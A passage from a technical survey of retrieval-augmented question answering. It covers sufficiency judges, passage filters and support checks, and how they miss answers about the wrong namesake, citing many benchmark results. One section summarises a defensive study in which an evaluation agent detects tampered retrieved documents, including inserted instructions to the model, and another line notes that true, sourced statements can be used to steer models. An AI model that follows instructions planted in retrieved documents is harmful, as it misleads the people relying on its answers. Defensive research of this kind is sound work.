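| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
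| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

When the documents were insufficient, all four models declined to answer at least half the time but still often gave a wrong answer. These are 2024 models and the set is small, so the exact rates matter less than the pattern.

On larger benchmarks, models also gave many right answers from documents that the rater had labeled insufficient. On MuSiQue, GPT-4o was right on 83.4% of questions with sufficient documents and on 61.4% of the others. Some of these answers came from the model's training, some were lucky guesses on yes/no questions, and some were correct guesses at what an ambiguous question meant. An inspector that blocked every insufficient case would lose these answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its answer.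 Among the answers the models gave, this raised the share that were right by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma.

The cases that matter most for grounded wrong answers are those where the rater found the documents sufficient but the answer was still wrong. Joren and colleagues looked at such cases and found several causes, including models failing to combine facts that were all present and gold answers conflicting with the documents. Confusions between namesakes would appear in the second group. They didn't count the cases in each group and couldn't determine the cause in a substantial number, so we can't tell from their data how often a model faithfully reported a fact about the wrong entity.

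The task remains hard for newer models. *SIN-Bench* (2026) tested whether models could reject inadequate evidence from scientific papers with text and figures. They rejected clearly irrelevant evidence almost every time. But on near misses, where the proposed answer was correct but its support was insufficient or ambiguous, Gemini 3 Pro was only 25.0% accurate and GPT-5 20.8%. Some of the near-miss labels may be debatable, because these were items on which the benchmark's own cross-checks disagreed.

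### Why grading passages one at a time fails

Self-RAG and CRAG grade each passage separately. *Verification Without Sufficiency* (Kumar, 2026) tested whether this can work for multi-hop questions. Kumar built a filter that scored each retrieved paragraph and dropped those with low scores. Before testing the filter's effect on answers, Kumar checked whether the scores could separate the "gold" paragraphs a question needs from distractors.

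The filter used three scores. A similarity score compared numerical representations of the question and the paragraph, much as a retriever does. An entailment score came from a small model that estimates whether one text implies another. Kumar gave this model the paragraph and the question rewritten as a statement. For example, "Who directed *Inception*?" became "a person directed *Inception*". A structural score compared grammatical roles such as subject and object, but it did poorly.

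He took 500 questions from each of three multi-hop benchmarks, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. Each question came with 10 or 20 paragraphs, an average of two or three of them gold. For comparison, he used 300 questions from SQuAD, where a single paragraph contains the answer, and paired each with nine distractor paragraphs from the same Wikipedia article.

The results are AUC (area under the curve) values. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen gold paragraph scores higher than a randomly chosen distractor, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. It doesn't depend on the filter's threshold.

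| Benchmark | Similarity | Entailment | Entailment, with the gold answer in the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.669 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.807 | 0.523 | 0.614 |
| MuSiQue | 0.762 | 0.560 | 0.632 |
| SQuAD (single-hop) | 0.933 | 0.927 | 0.951 |

Kumar contrasts the multi-hop entailment scores of 0.643, 0.523 and 0.560 with 0.951 on SQuAD. The SQuAD figure comes from the version that includes the gold answer, which no working system could use. The comparable SQuAD figure is 0.927, still far above the multi-hop scores.

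His explanation is that the answer to a multi-hop question is usually in a paragraph about an entity that the question doesn't name. One HotpotQA question asks what government position was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. The full answer requires both the film's page, which identifies her as Shirley Temple, and Temple's page, which gives the position. The question never mentions Temple, so a checker that compares her page with the question has little to connect them.

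The similarity scores fit this explanation well. On HotpotQA questions of this type, similarity separated the paragraph named in the question from distractors with an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.796 for the paragraph containing the answer. On comparison questions in 2WikiMultihopQA, which name both entities, the two figures were nearly equal (0.976 and 0.974). The entailment scores are less consistent. Entailment separated the named paragraph better on the HotpotQA questions (0.695 against 0.605), but on MuSiQue it separated the paragraph with the answer slightly better (0.590 against 0.541). Both MuSiQue figures are close to chance, so entailment there barely distinguishes either kind of paragraph from distractors.

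Because a single paragraph may never be enough, Kumar tested pairs of paragraphs on HotpotQA. Using pairs raised the AUC from 0.664 to 0.881 when the statement included the gold answer, and from 0.620 to 0.811 when it did not. Longer text does not explain the improvement, since pairs of gold paragraphs were the shortest, at 148 words on average. The model gave these pairs a mean entailment probability of 0.540. Pairs of a gold paragraph and a distractor averaged 172 words and got only 0.127, less than a quarter of that score. The model could therefore recognize adequate evidence when it had all of it, but gave disproportionately low scores when it had only half.

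Kumar then measured how the filter affected answers by giving five retrieved paragraphs to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with and without filtering. Filtering reduced exact match from 47.0% to 33.6% on HotpotQA, from 34.0% to 27.8% on 2WikiMultihopQA, and from 20.9% to 9.7% on two-hop MuSiQue questions. The filter kept only 1.2 paragraphs per question on average and let through between 35% and 46% of the gold ones. Lowering the threshold would not have solved this, because even at the most permissive setting he tried, the filter rejected about 84% of the gold paragraphs that contained the answer.

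The filter generally did more damage with larger answering models, presumably because a stronger model could have made better use of the missing evidence. On HotpotQA, it trailed the best practical alternative by 4.6 points with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and by 19.4 points with a 3-billion-parameter model. Scoring pairs of paragraphs worked better than scoring single paragraphs, but it still did not beat using all five. Despite the good AUC, the highest-scoring pair was the right one only 44.4% of the time.

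Kumar's entailment models had at most 435 million parameters and all came from one family. The results don't directly measure Self-RAG, CRAG or a large language model acting as an inspector, and any of these might do better. But a better model would face the same difficulty if it had to judge one passage at a time against the whole question. PRISMA's Context Inspector avoids this because it reads all the documents together and has the current subquestion, although its lenient rule often requires only that the key entity appear.

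### Judging against the subquestion

Kumar's fix is to check paragraphs against the current subquestion instead of the original question. MuSiQue makes this easy to test because its gold decomposition lists the subquestions for each question and the paragraph that supports each one. Kumar took a later hop from each of 500 questions and measured how well the entailment model picked out the supporting paragraphs from 9,997 candidates in total.

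| Basis for the statement | AUC |
|---|---|
| Original question | 0.546 |
| Gold subquestion | 0.840 |
| Gold subquestion with its gold answer | 0.936 |
| Automatic subquestion, written from the question alone | 0.533 |
| Automatic subquestion, written from the question and the top retrieved paragraph | 0.637 |

With gold subquestions, the check worked about as well on four-hop questions (0.804) as on two-hop questions (0.848). The model and the paragraphs had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the better questions.

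The automatic subquestions came from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and were much less useful. Without a retrieved paragraph, the model could not identify the bridge entity. With one, it achieved 31% of the possible improvement, nearly all of it on two-hop questions. Kumar had asked it for a single follow-up question, which is not enough when three hops remain. The result also depended on the first retrieval, with an AUC of 0.661 when the top paragraph was a gold one and 0.546 otherwise, the same as with the original question. Kumar did not test whether the repaired check leads to better answers.

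The repair has a weakness that can only be inferred, because Kumar's experiment could not reveal it. He wrote each later subquestion by filling the placeholder with the gold answer to the earlier one. A running system has to use its own earlier answer, so the check depends on that answer being the right bridge entity, much as PRISMA's Reasoning Inspector does. If the earlier answer is "Paul Haggis", the check should give Haggis's biography a high score and approve a chain built on the wrong director. Better subquestions could make that chain look more convincing, since each page would closely match its subquestion. The 0.546 after a bad first retrieval measures how well the check finds the right later paragraph, not how often it approves a paragraph about the wrong entity.

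A larger model can run the same kind of check without a separate entailment score. Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether all the passages retrieved so far, taken together, answered each subquestion. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 92% of 200 examples. Across 6,404 steps from MuSiQue, it classified the evidence as sufficient for 68.5% of first hops but only 18.5% of fourth hops.

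Mo and colleagues also tried searching the passages for the expected answer. This counted 59.8% of all steps as answerable, compared with 49.1% when GPT-4.1-mini judged them, because a passage can contain the right name or date without stating the needed fact. They hid the expected answer from GPT-4.1-mini so that it could not just search for it. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a passage about a namesake could pass the model's check too.

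### A judge that lists what is missing

*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge to decide whether the evidence is sufficient to answer a question. The judge receives the original question and the evidence gathered so far, but no proposed answer, and it must not use knowledge from training. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge lists the missing information as "gap items", each with four fields: a category such as "bridge entity" or "attribute", the entity concerned, the type of fact needed, and a short description. The system adds the entity and the type of fact to the original question to form the next search query. After each search, another model selects the useful sentences and adds them to the evidence. The system searches at most four times.

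One published run shows why it helps to keep the original question in view. The task was to identify the man Fredric Rieders had testified against, described in the question as having killed as many as 60 patients and serving three consecutive life terms in Florence, Colorado. The first gap item was the person Rieders had testified against, and the search found Michael Swango, a doctor who had killed up to 60 patients. Before accepting this answer, the judge requested evidence about Swango's sentence, and the next search confirmed the life terms and the prison in Florence. Such a check could catch a rival entity whenever the question contains a detail that doesn't fit it, but the question about the director of *Crash* contains no such detail.

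The judge is a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B. Li and colleagues ran their system on training questions, recorded the evidence after each search, and had GPT-4o-mini label these snapshots. They discarded labels that were malformed or that clearly conflicted with whether the system had retrieved every page the benchmark lists as necessary (the gold pages), which left 2,804 snapshots. PRISMA's filter checked only final answers, whereas this one compares each snapshot with the gold pages. It should remove at least some cases in which GPT-4o-mini approved a rival's page, but it doesn't correct them.

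On HotpotQA, the full system reached an exact match of 43.3%, compared with 39.2% with an untrained judge and 27.5% without a judge. The judge improves the system, though much of the benefit comes from better searches rather than from its verdicts on sufficiency.

Li and colleagues also compared the judge's verdicts with an external standard, which counted the evidence as sufficient if the titles of the retrieved pages included all the gold titles. By this measure, the judge wrongly labeled the evidence sufficient in 6.44% of cases and insufficient in 31.60%. These appear to be shares of all cases, which would mean that the verdict matched the standard about 62% of the time. Most of the errors are sufficient evidence labeled insufficient, which leads to an extra search instead of a wrong answer.

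Comparing titles helps in studying entity errors. If the gold page is about Cronenberg's film and the judge approves a page about Haggis's film, the approval counts as a mistake. The rater in *Sufficient Context* could approve the same page and be scored as right. But the 6.44% includes both these cases and ordinary gaps in the evidence, and Li and colleagues don't separate them.

Titles can also make evidence look more complete than it is. Mo and colleagues found that in 1,749 of 6,401 steps on MuSiQue, the system had retrieved the gold passage but GPT-4.1-mini did not find the needed fact in the evidence. The count falls to 598 if it considers only each step's own retrieval. Some of these cases may be mistakes by GPT-4.1-mini, which was stricter than the human annotators in 12 of their 16 disagreements. S2G-RAG keeps only selected sentences, which Li and colleagues acknowledge can remove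 context that helps to tell entities apart, such as the year of a film.

In the published failure, the system answered with a rival entity. The question was which national historic district is near a village in the town of Philipstown, New York. The gold answer was the Valhalla Highlands Historic District, but the system never found that page. It answered with the Cold Spring Historic District because it found that Cold Spring is a village in Philipstown and that the village center is on the National Register under that name. This answer is well supported, and it arguably fits because the question is vague.

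The judge had correctly returned "insufficient" every time, but the system answered anyway because it had used up its four searches and had no option to decline. The gap items also give no sign that the judge had detected two competing districts. By the last search, they were about a building named the Fish and Fur Club.

### What these experiments can show about entity errors

Most experiments on sufficiency create bad evidence by removing something from good evidence. *SURE-RAG* (2026) removes a necessary fact, or substitutes passages that share many words with the question but lack the required link. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) replaces a passage with a distractor, deletes a passage, or pairs the evidence with a question it can't answer. It also warns that such methods can leave unintended clues. For example, a shorter set of documents may reveal that something is missing.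 These tests measure whether a checker detects a gap, but there may be no gap when a page about a rival entity supplies a complete answer.

*SURE-RAG* also swaps entities, but in the answer rather than the evidence. The documents then contradict the altered answer, so a careful reader can catch the swap. This does not test the *Crash* error, where the documents and the answer agree.

In *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) gave a model four versions of the evidence for each question, from unrelated to more than sufficient. The second version mentioned the right topic or entity but lacked a fact needed either to connect the hops or to tell entities apart. A small model trained on these sets declined to answer on 93.4% of the insufficient versions. It still had trouble when the documents mentioned the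 right entities but lacked the connecting evidence. Sato and colleagues don't report separate results for cases where the missing fact was needed to tell entities apart.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhang and Sun (2026), *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough*, although their experiment was not designed around rivals. They deleted a necessary fact from the whole document collection, then searched for other passages that stated it and deleted those too. They also excluded questions that the models could answer from memory. A system should then decline to answer, but the collection still contains pages about similar entities that might seem to supply the missing fact.

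Several existing methods often answered anyway. The method from *Sufficient Context*, which combines a sufficiency label with the model's confidence, answered 24.8% of the altered questions from 2WikiMultihopQA and 18.2% of those from MuSiQue. S2G-RAG answered 22.5% and 9.4%. Its trained judge is not public, so Zhang and Sun used the general model Qwen3-8B. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the rates fell to 5.2% and 2.4%, but S2G-RAG also answered only 31.3% and 13.3% of the original questions, for which the evidence was available.

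Zhang and Sun's own system, CERTIFY, splits a question into single facts and links each one to a passage that states it. They found that most false links led to a passage about another entity, often one with nearly the same name, so they added an entity check. The check accepts a passage if the subquestion contains every word of the passage's title. Otherwise, a language model must confirm that the passage gives the fact for the right entity. The check reduced the share of altered questions that CERTIFY answered from 20.6% to 8.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA and from 13.2% to 7.6% on MuSiQue. This suggests that confusion between entities caused a large part of the false acceptances, although the check may also have blocked some for other reasons.

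Neither part of the check is fully reliable. When Zhang and Sun searched 21 million Wikipedia passages, the language model approved entities with nearly the same name in 43 of 65 steps, even though they had asked it about the exact entity. The title rule would also fail on *Crash* because it ignores anything in parentheses, so "Crash (2004 film)" becomes "Crash" and matches a subquestion about the 1996 film.

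*KEEP-Bench* (2026) deliberately tests for rival entities. It measures whether important evidence survives when a system shortens its documents, and it gives the judge, GPT-5.2, a list of the entities that share an ambiguous name. Evidence does not count as support if it is about another entity on the list or has kept only the ambiguous name. With such a list, a judge would know that there are two films named *Crash*, whereas an ordinary inspector has to discover this from the documents or the question.

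Retrieved documents may not help models much in recognizing ambiguous questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) asked models whether questions were ambiguous, with and without retrieved documents. The documents made the models better at recognizing unambiguous questions, but accuracy on ambiguous questions stayed about the same for most models and fell for some.

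## Experiments on support checks when entities are confused

After a system writes an answer, an inspector such as PRISMA's Reasoning Inspector can check whether the answer is grounded. Researchers also call groundedness "faithfulness" and usually measure it separately from correctness.

### How a support check works

A typical support check has three steps. A language model splits the answer into short claims that can each be true or false. A checker compares each claim with the documents. The share of claims that pass is the answer's score. FActScore, a widely used measure that Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, defines the score of an answer y as

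FS(y) = (claims in y that the source C supports) / (all claims in y)

where C is the whole source, such as Wikipedia.

The checker can be an entailment model, like the one in Kumar's filter, or a prompted general language model. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) gives the model the source passages and one statement, and asks for a yes or no on whether the source fully supports the statement. When there are several documents, support from one is usually enough. The *SIGIR 2025 -- LiveRAG Challenge Report* (2025), which describes a competition for RAG systems, counted a claim as supported if at least one retrieved passage entailed it.

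In these comparisons, the verdict depends only on the claim and the passages, not on the user's question. A correctness judge, such as the one in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), also needs the question and the expected answer, which only a benchmark can supply.

The same prompt can measure either support or correctness, depending on what it is given as context. The groundedness judge in *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a benchmark on Canadian case law, rates from 0 to 2 how well a "context" supports an assertion. The published template uses the gold answer as the context, so the judge measures agreement with the gold answer. If the template used retrieved documents instead, the judge would give full marks to any answer they support, even one about the wrong entity.

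### A true claim about the wrong John Knox

One example is the earlier question about the year the writer of *The First Blast of the Trumpet* died. The writer was John Knox, the Scottish religious reformer, who died in 1572. Another John Knox, a Scottish bookseller, died in 1790. The retriever could return encyclopedia entries on both men, and the system could answer "1790".

The checker needs a full sentence, so the system turns the answer into "John Knox died in 1790". The bookseller's entry supports that sentence, so the claim passes. A longer answer, "John Knox, who wrote *The First Blast of the Trumpet*, died in 1790", may also pass, because the first step splits it into two claims, each true of a different John Knox.

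| Claim that the checker receives | Entry that supports it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| John Knox died in 1790 | The bookseller's | Supported |
| John Knox wrote *The First Blast of the Trumpet* | The reformer's | Supported |
| The John Knox who wrote *The First Blast of the Trumpet* died in 1790 | Neither | Not supported |

Only the last version keeps the detail that identifies the right man. The question and the documents contain everything needed to reject "1790", so a better check could catch this error. Keeping more context would not help a check catch the error in "London, Ontario", because the question about *Crash* has no identifying detail.

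*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about an influential film director of the 1930s that splits into "He was a director", which no one can check without knowing who "he" is. The usual remedy is decontextualization, rewriting a claim so that it makes sense alone. In the method the paper uses, a language model first lists the ambiguities in the sentence and then rewrites it to resolve them.

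Wanner and colleagues scored the same set of biographies, written by 12 language models, with several versions of this procedure. Bare claims averaged a FActScore of 33.0%, and the same claims with context added averaged 46.0%. They then gave the checker both forms of a claim and told it to verify only the short one, using the longer one to understand it. Scores under this method ranged from 41.5% to 61.5%, depending on how they prepared the claims and the context.

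So the score can almost double without any change to the text being scored. A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, since added context can introduce easily confirmed facts that the check counts again with each claim. Adding a name also doesn't identify a person if two people share it. Wanner and colleagues point out that if there were a second Quentin Tarantino, some further detail would be needed to tell the two apart.

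### Biographies made from several people

In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) measured how much a support check misses when people share a name. They took 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 people on average. For each name, they retrieved five passages and asked language models to write a biography from them. The passages kept their page titles, including labels such as "(Swimmer)", so the models had the information they needed to tell people apart.

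Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer of that name and the death year to an American football coach of the same name. Every claim in the biography has support somewhere in Wikipedia, so its FActScore is 100%, although no such person existed. Citation recall, which measures whether the cited documents support each statement, has the same weakness.

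Chiang and Lee's alternative, D-FActScore, first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. It then finds the Wikipedia page that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that page alone. In the earlier formula, the set C becomes C*ᵢ, the page chosen for group i. A biography of John Hemming that mixed three men scored 100% on the old measure and 71% on D-FActScore.

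Human annotators applied both measures to 100 biographies from each of three models. The table gives the percentage of claims that passed.

| Model | Any person's page may support a claim | One page must support the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on the stricter measure. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which raises its FActScore, but worse at telling the people in them apart. A designer who chose between the two by FActScore would pick the model that mixes people up more.

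An automatic version of the stricter check detected only part of the drop in scores that human checkers found. GPT-3.5 grouped the claims well, and its average count of distinct people was within 0.1 of the annotators'. But Llama's score fell by only 8.9 points, from 95.3% to 86.4%, compared with 16.4 points with human checkers.

D-FActScore tests whether a biography is consistently about one person, not whether that is the person the user meant. An accurate biography of the swimmer would score 100% for a user who wanted the coach, because the method picks whichever page best matches the claims. The models' choices were also no guide to whom a user would want. When the passages described several people but the biography covered only one, that person was the most viewed on Wikipedia in only 45–55% of cases.

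### Retrieving the wrong namesake

Retrievers have long had trouble with shared names too. *Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test built from AmbER sets, which are groups of Wikipedia entities with the same name. Each query contains enough information to identify the entity. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" must be about a jazz trombonist rather than the far better-known president.

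They ran about 80,000 queries through four retrievers of the time and recorded how often a namesake's page ranked above the right one. They summarize this as happening about twice as often when the query was about a less popular entity. That figure is cautious, since the rate more than doubled for every retriever on every task and often rose much further for questions about people.

| Retriever | Namesake ranked higher, popular person (%) | Namesake ranked higher, less popular person (%) |
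|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (word overlap) | 27.9 | 76.1 |
| DPR (similarity of meaning) | 2.6 | 27.0 |
| BLINK (entity linking) | 4.4 | 27.6 |
| Bootleg (entity linking) | 3.7 | 28.7 |

The queries were easy for humans. Seven volunteers, shown about 120 questions with three candidate pages each, chose the right page 100% of the time for questions about people and 97.9% of the time for questions about other entities. Models that received the right page did about as well on less popular entities as on popular ones, so their weakness was in finding the page.

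An inspector has some chance of catching this kind of error. If the retriever returns only the president's page, the page won't mention a trombone, and the inspector can notice that the instrument is missing. Chen and colleagues deliberately left out questions such as "Where was Abe Lincoln born?", which every namesake's page can answer. On those questions a wrong page yields a fully supported answer, so the AmbER results don't measure how often that happens.

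More recent work shows that a matching name is weak evidence in such cases. *HELEA* (2026) studies how to decide whether entries in two databases describe the same entity. On one standard test set, comparing names put the right entry first 99.9% of the time. The paper then introduces a harder set of 29,718 pairs, about half of them mismatches, in which most of the wrong candidates share the right entity's name. Name matching was 41.1% accurate on this set, which is worse than chance. An inspector that mainly checks whether the key entity appears in the documents relies on the same kind of clue.

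### When the documents describe several namesakes

Retrieving a page for every entity that shares a name doesn't guarantee a clear answer. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) tested this with 36,098 questions built from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages. Each question contains an ambiguous name, and the documents give a different answer for each entity with that name. Language models generated the questions, and Lee and colleagues found faults in about six of the 100 they inspected.

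One question asks in which state Judge Day was born. The documents describe three judges named Day, born in Alabama, Rhode Island and Ohio. Lee and colleagues sorted the answers into five categories. The table shows how often GPT-4's answers to 500 questions fell into each category, first with only an instruction in the prompt and then with two worked examples.

| Category | What the answer does | Instruction only (%) | With two examples (%) |
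|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Names all three judges, each with his state | 38.9 | 58.6 |
| Partial | Names one or two of the judges, with their states | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Ohio" | 12.0 | 3.4 |
| Merged | "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio" | 21.0 | 12.8 |
| No answer | Declines | 3.1 | 1.2 |

Without examples, a third of GPT-4's answers were ambiguous or merged, so a reader could not tell which judge a fact belonged to. GPT-3.5 did worse, with 39.1% of its answers in those two categories and only 7.0% complete. The difficulty was keeping the entities apart, since all five models in the study found the answer much more reliably when given only one document.

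Partial answers are less dangerous than ambiguous ones. A user who wanted Edward William Day can notice the mismatch if the answer says that William Louis Day was born in Ohio, but not if it says only "Judge Day was born in Ohio." However, Lee and colleagues accept that giving one entity's answer without a label can be more useful than declining when that entity is much more likely to be the one meant.

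Ambiguous and merged answers would probably pass most support checks, because each state in the merged answer has a document to support it when checked separately. Lee and colleagues didn't run a support checker, but they did measure the share of words in each model's answers that came from the documents. It was at least 84% for every model and about 90% for GPT-4, which gave the most complete answers. This kind of word overlap is barely affected by whether an answer keeps the judges separate.

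The AmbER and *AmbigDocs* results are now out of date as measurements of models, and current systems probably confuse namesakes less often. GPT-4 improved when given two worked examples, which suggests that it could already do better than its default behavior. But the error has not disappeared. *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect unsupported statements, includes misattribution among the errors those programs miss. It defines misattribution to include applying facts about one entity to another and merging details from separate cases.

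### An evaluation agent and swapped entities

A support check normally takes the documents as trustworthy. Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built an "evaluation agent" that also looks for signs of tampering. It combines three scores into a Trust Index:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how strongly the documents entail the answer, C measures how well the documents agree with one another, and P is the estimated probability that someone has tampered with them. The agent trusts the result if T is at least 0.5. When P exceeds 0.70, a further penalty cuts T by up to 40%, because otherwise high scores for F and C could hide an obvious attack.

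Giri and colleagues tested the agent on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. They ran 50 questions with clean documents and the same 50 with 30% of the documents altered, which gave 15 altered cases for each type of change.

| Change to the document | Altered cases detected (%) |
|---|---|
| Inserted an instruction to the model | 100 |
| Added a contradicting statement | 53.3 |
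| Added false qualifiers | 20.0 |
| Swapped entities or numbers | 0 |

The agent raised almost no false alarms in these tests, so its approvals were not just random. There were so few cases that the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate on swaps runs from 0 to 20.4%. The average detection rate over two repeated runs was 3.3%. These rates may be slightly too low, because Giri and colleagues counted a miss even if the altered document never reached the agent.

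The ranking follows from what the agent checks for. An inserted instruction contains telltale phrases and clashes with the rest of the document, and documents with one had an average P of about 0.99. Swapping a name leaves an ordinary sentence, and the average P for those documents was about 0.32. In a test that mixed the four types of change, retrieving five documents instead of three made no difference. The entailment score alone caught none of the altered cases in the mixed test, because an answer taken from an altered document still follows from that document.

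Swaps were easier to detect in a second test, on 40 rules for writing secure software. The agent caught 7 of 12 swaps, since a changed identifier or value often conflicted with another rule. But it also raised 17 false alarms on 68 clean cases, so its overall accuracy was 72.5%, while accepting every case as clean would have scored 85%. Checking documents against each other can also cause false alarms when two people share a name. Correct entries on two men called John Knox give different death years, and a checker that takes them for one man would report a contradiction.

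Giri and colleagues conclude that this is a limit of the design that changing thresholds or weights would not remove, and they propose consulting an outside knowledge base such as Wikidata. The proposal makes sense for their kind of swap, because the altered document is false and checking it against an independent record can reveal the error.

Checking whether a fact is true won't catch an answer about a namesake, because the fact is true of that other person. Wikidata could confirm that a John Knox died in 1790. To reject the answer, the system would have to look up who wrote *The First Blast of the Trumpet*, identify that particular Knox and compare his death year with the proposed one. The knowledge base helps when the system uses it to identify the entity. If the system only looks for another source that agrees with the claim, a wrong answer could seem more secure.

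Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* that true, sourced statements can lead models to wrong decisions and still pass support checks, so an attacker doesn't need false documents.

### How often grounded answers are wrong

Many evaluations now report groundedness and correctness side by side. *Orbit AI* (2026), which tests agents on questions about company documents, notes that a response may be faithful but incorrect. Separate averages don't show how often that happens. If 80% of answers are grounded and 80% are correct, anywhere from 0 to 20% could be grounded but wrong. Measuring that share requires scoring both properties on the same answers and reporting how often they occur together.

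*From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026) evaluates four systems that answer questions about long conversations. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, assessed whether the original conversations supported each answer, without seeing the reference answer or any correctness label. The last column below shows the share of grounded answers that were not correct.

| System | Fully grounded (%) | Fully grounded and correct (%) | Grounded answers that were not correct (%) |
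|---|---|---|---|
| NEMORI | 62.2 | 55.4 | 10.9 |
| MemR³ | 66.4 | 58.9 | 11.3 |
| SimpleMem | 82.3 | 73.6 | 10.6 |
| QEMem | 77.7 | 73.2 | 5.8 |

An inspector that approved exactly the answers the judge considered fully grounded would have made false acceptances in 6% to 11% of its approvals. This is a useful estimate of the size of the problem, but not of the share caused by rival entities, because some of the answers were incomplete, such as those that left out an item from a list. The judge also read the passages that annotators had marked as the right evidence, the surrounding text and some further search results. A running inspector often has only what the retriever found, and if that is all about a namesake, more wrong answers would count as grounded.

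SimpleMem has the highest groundedness in the table but leads QEMem by only 0.4 points in answers that are both grounded and correct. Better grounding doesn't bring an equal improvement in correctness. *RAGentA* (2025) found the same with a multi-agent system. On 500 questions with the same initial documents, the system scored 10.7% higher than a basic RAG system on faithfulness but only 1.1% higher on correctness.

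The opposite mismatch, a right answer without full support, can be far more common. *MuninAI* (2026) tested two recent models, Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, as research assistants that choose their own searches. Their accuracy was 86.9% and 87.4%, but the retrieved documents supported every claim in only 20% of Qwen3.6's answers and 12% of Qwen3.8's. Most of the right answers must therefore have included at least one unsupported claim, and an inspector that required full support would have rejected them.

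*Beyond Correctness* (2025) gives one likely reason for this. It found that search agents trained with rewards only for the final answer often reasoned in ways that were unfaithful to the text they had retrieved. Such training also rewards correct answers that come from a remembered fact or a lucky guess, so it gives the agent little incentive to stay close to its sources.

All these figures depend on the judge. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a small pilot study, compared automatic verdicts with its author's own on 20 responses. A purpose-built judge matched the author's verdict on 19, and RAGAS, a standard tool for scoring faithfulness, matched it on 15. RAGAS flagged unsupported claims in all 20, including the five that the author considered clean. It counted advice, arithmetic on numbers from the documents, and even "I don't have that information" as unsupported claims.

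When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Claude Haiku 4.5 as the pilot's judge, the measured rate of unsupported additions rose from 0.25 to 0.56 on Haiku's own answers and from 0.26 to 0.41 on a Llama model's. Haiku was a lenient judge in general, and perhaps more lenient toward its own answers. A stronger judge would probably catch more invented details, but the bookseller's entry supports "John Knox died in 1790", so even a strict judge should approve it.

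To count the wrong answers caused by confused entities, a benchmark has to score the entity separately. *DRBENCHER* (2026) describes entities without naming them and requires the model to write the entity and the answer on separate lines, so a correct calculation about the wrong company can be distinguished from an arithmetic mistake. This still depends on each question fitting only one entity. Human reviewers of the benchmark disagreed in 38 of 159 paired judgments, and in 15 of those the question was ambiguous or had more than one valid answer.

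## Experiments on checking each reasoning step

In a multi-hop system, later searches depend on the bridge entity chosen earlier. The retrieval system *HyperProve* (Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues, 2026) makes this dependence explicit by starting each new search from up to ten facts connected to the previous answer and its evidence, plus up to ten it finds afresh. It answered 71.6% of MuSiQue questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the best competing method. But if the previous answer is "Paul Haggis", up to half of the starting points lead to more facts about Haggis.

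An inspector that checks every hop can compare one small claim at a time with its evidence, so it might catch a wrong bridge entity and trigger a repair before later hops rely on it. This should also limit how much errors accumulate over hops. Three systems from 2026, StepGap, GraphRail and SAFE, test this idea.

### How the checks work

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGap*, sort faulty steps into three types and give each its own repair.

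| Gap type | What is wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted claim | The claim conflicts with the evidence, or the step pursues the wrong entity or relation | Retract the claim |
| Irrelevant evidence | The evidence is about a different entity or relation | Search again |
| Missing bridge | The evidence is about the right entity but does not establish the claim | Search for the connecting fact |

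The checker has five stages, A to E. GPT-4.1-mini runs the first three in one call, and a small entailment model runs the last two. Stage A compares the step with the question. Stage B checks any statement that the answer cannot be determined. Stage C confirms that the retrieved page is about the right entity and copies out a supporting quote. Stage D tests whether the quote implies the claim. If a final answer has no quote of its own, Stage E looks for support in the evidence from earlier steps.

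The entailment model receives only the claim and a piece of evidence, which Ji and colleagues consider an advantage. One question was how many passengers the airline operating in Whitehorse, Yukon, handled in 2012, and according to the document, the terminal handled 294,000. A version with GPT-4.1-mini at every stage rejected this answer because a terminal is not an airline, while the entailment model accepted it. The answer was correct because the terminal had only one commercial airline, but the same leniency could lead the model to accept a fact about the wrong entity.

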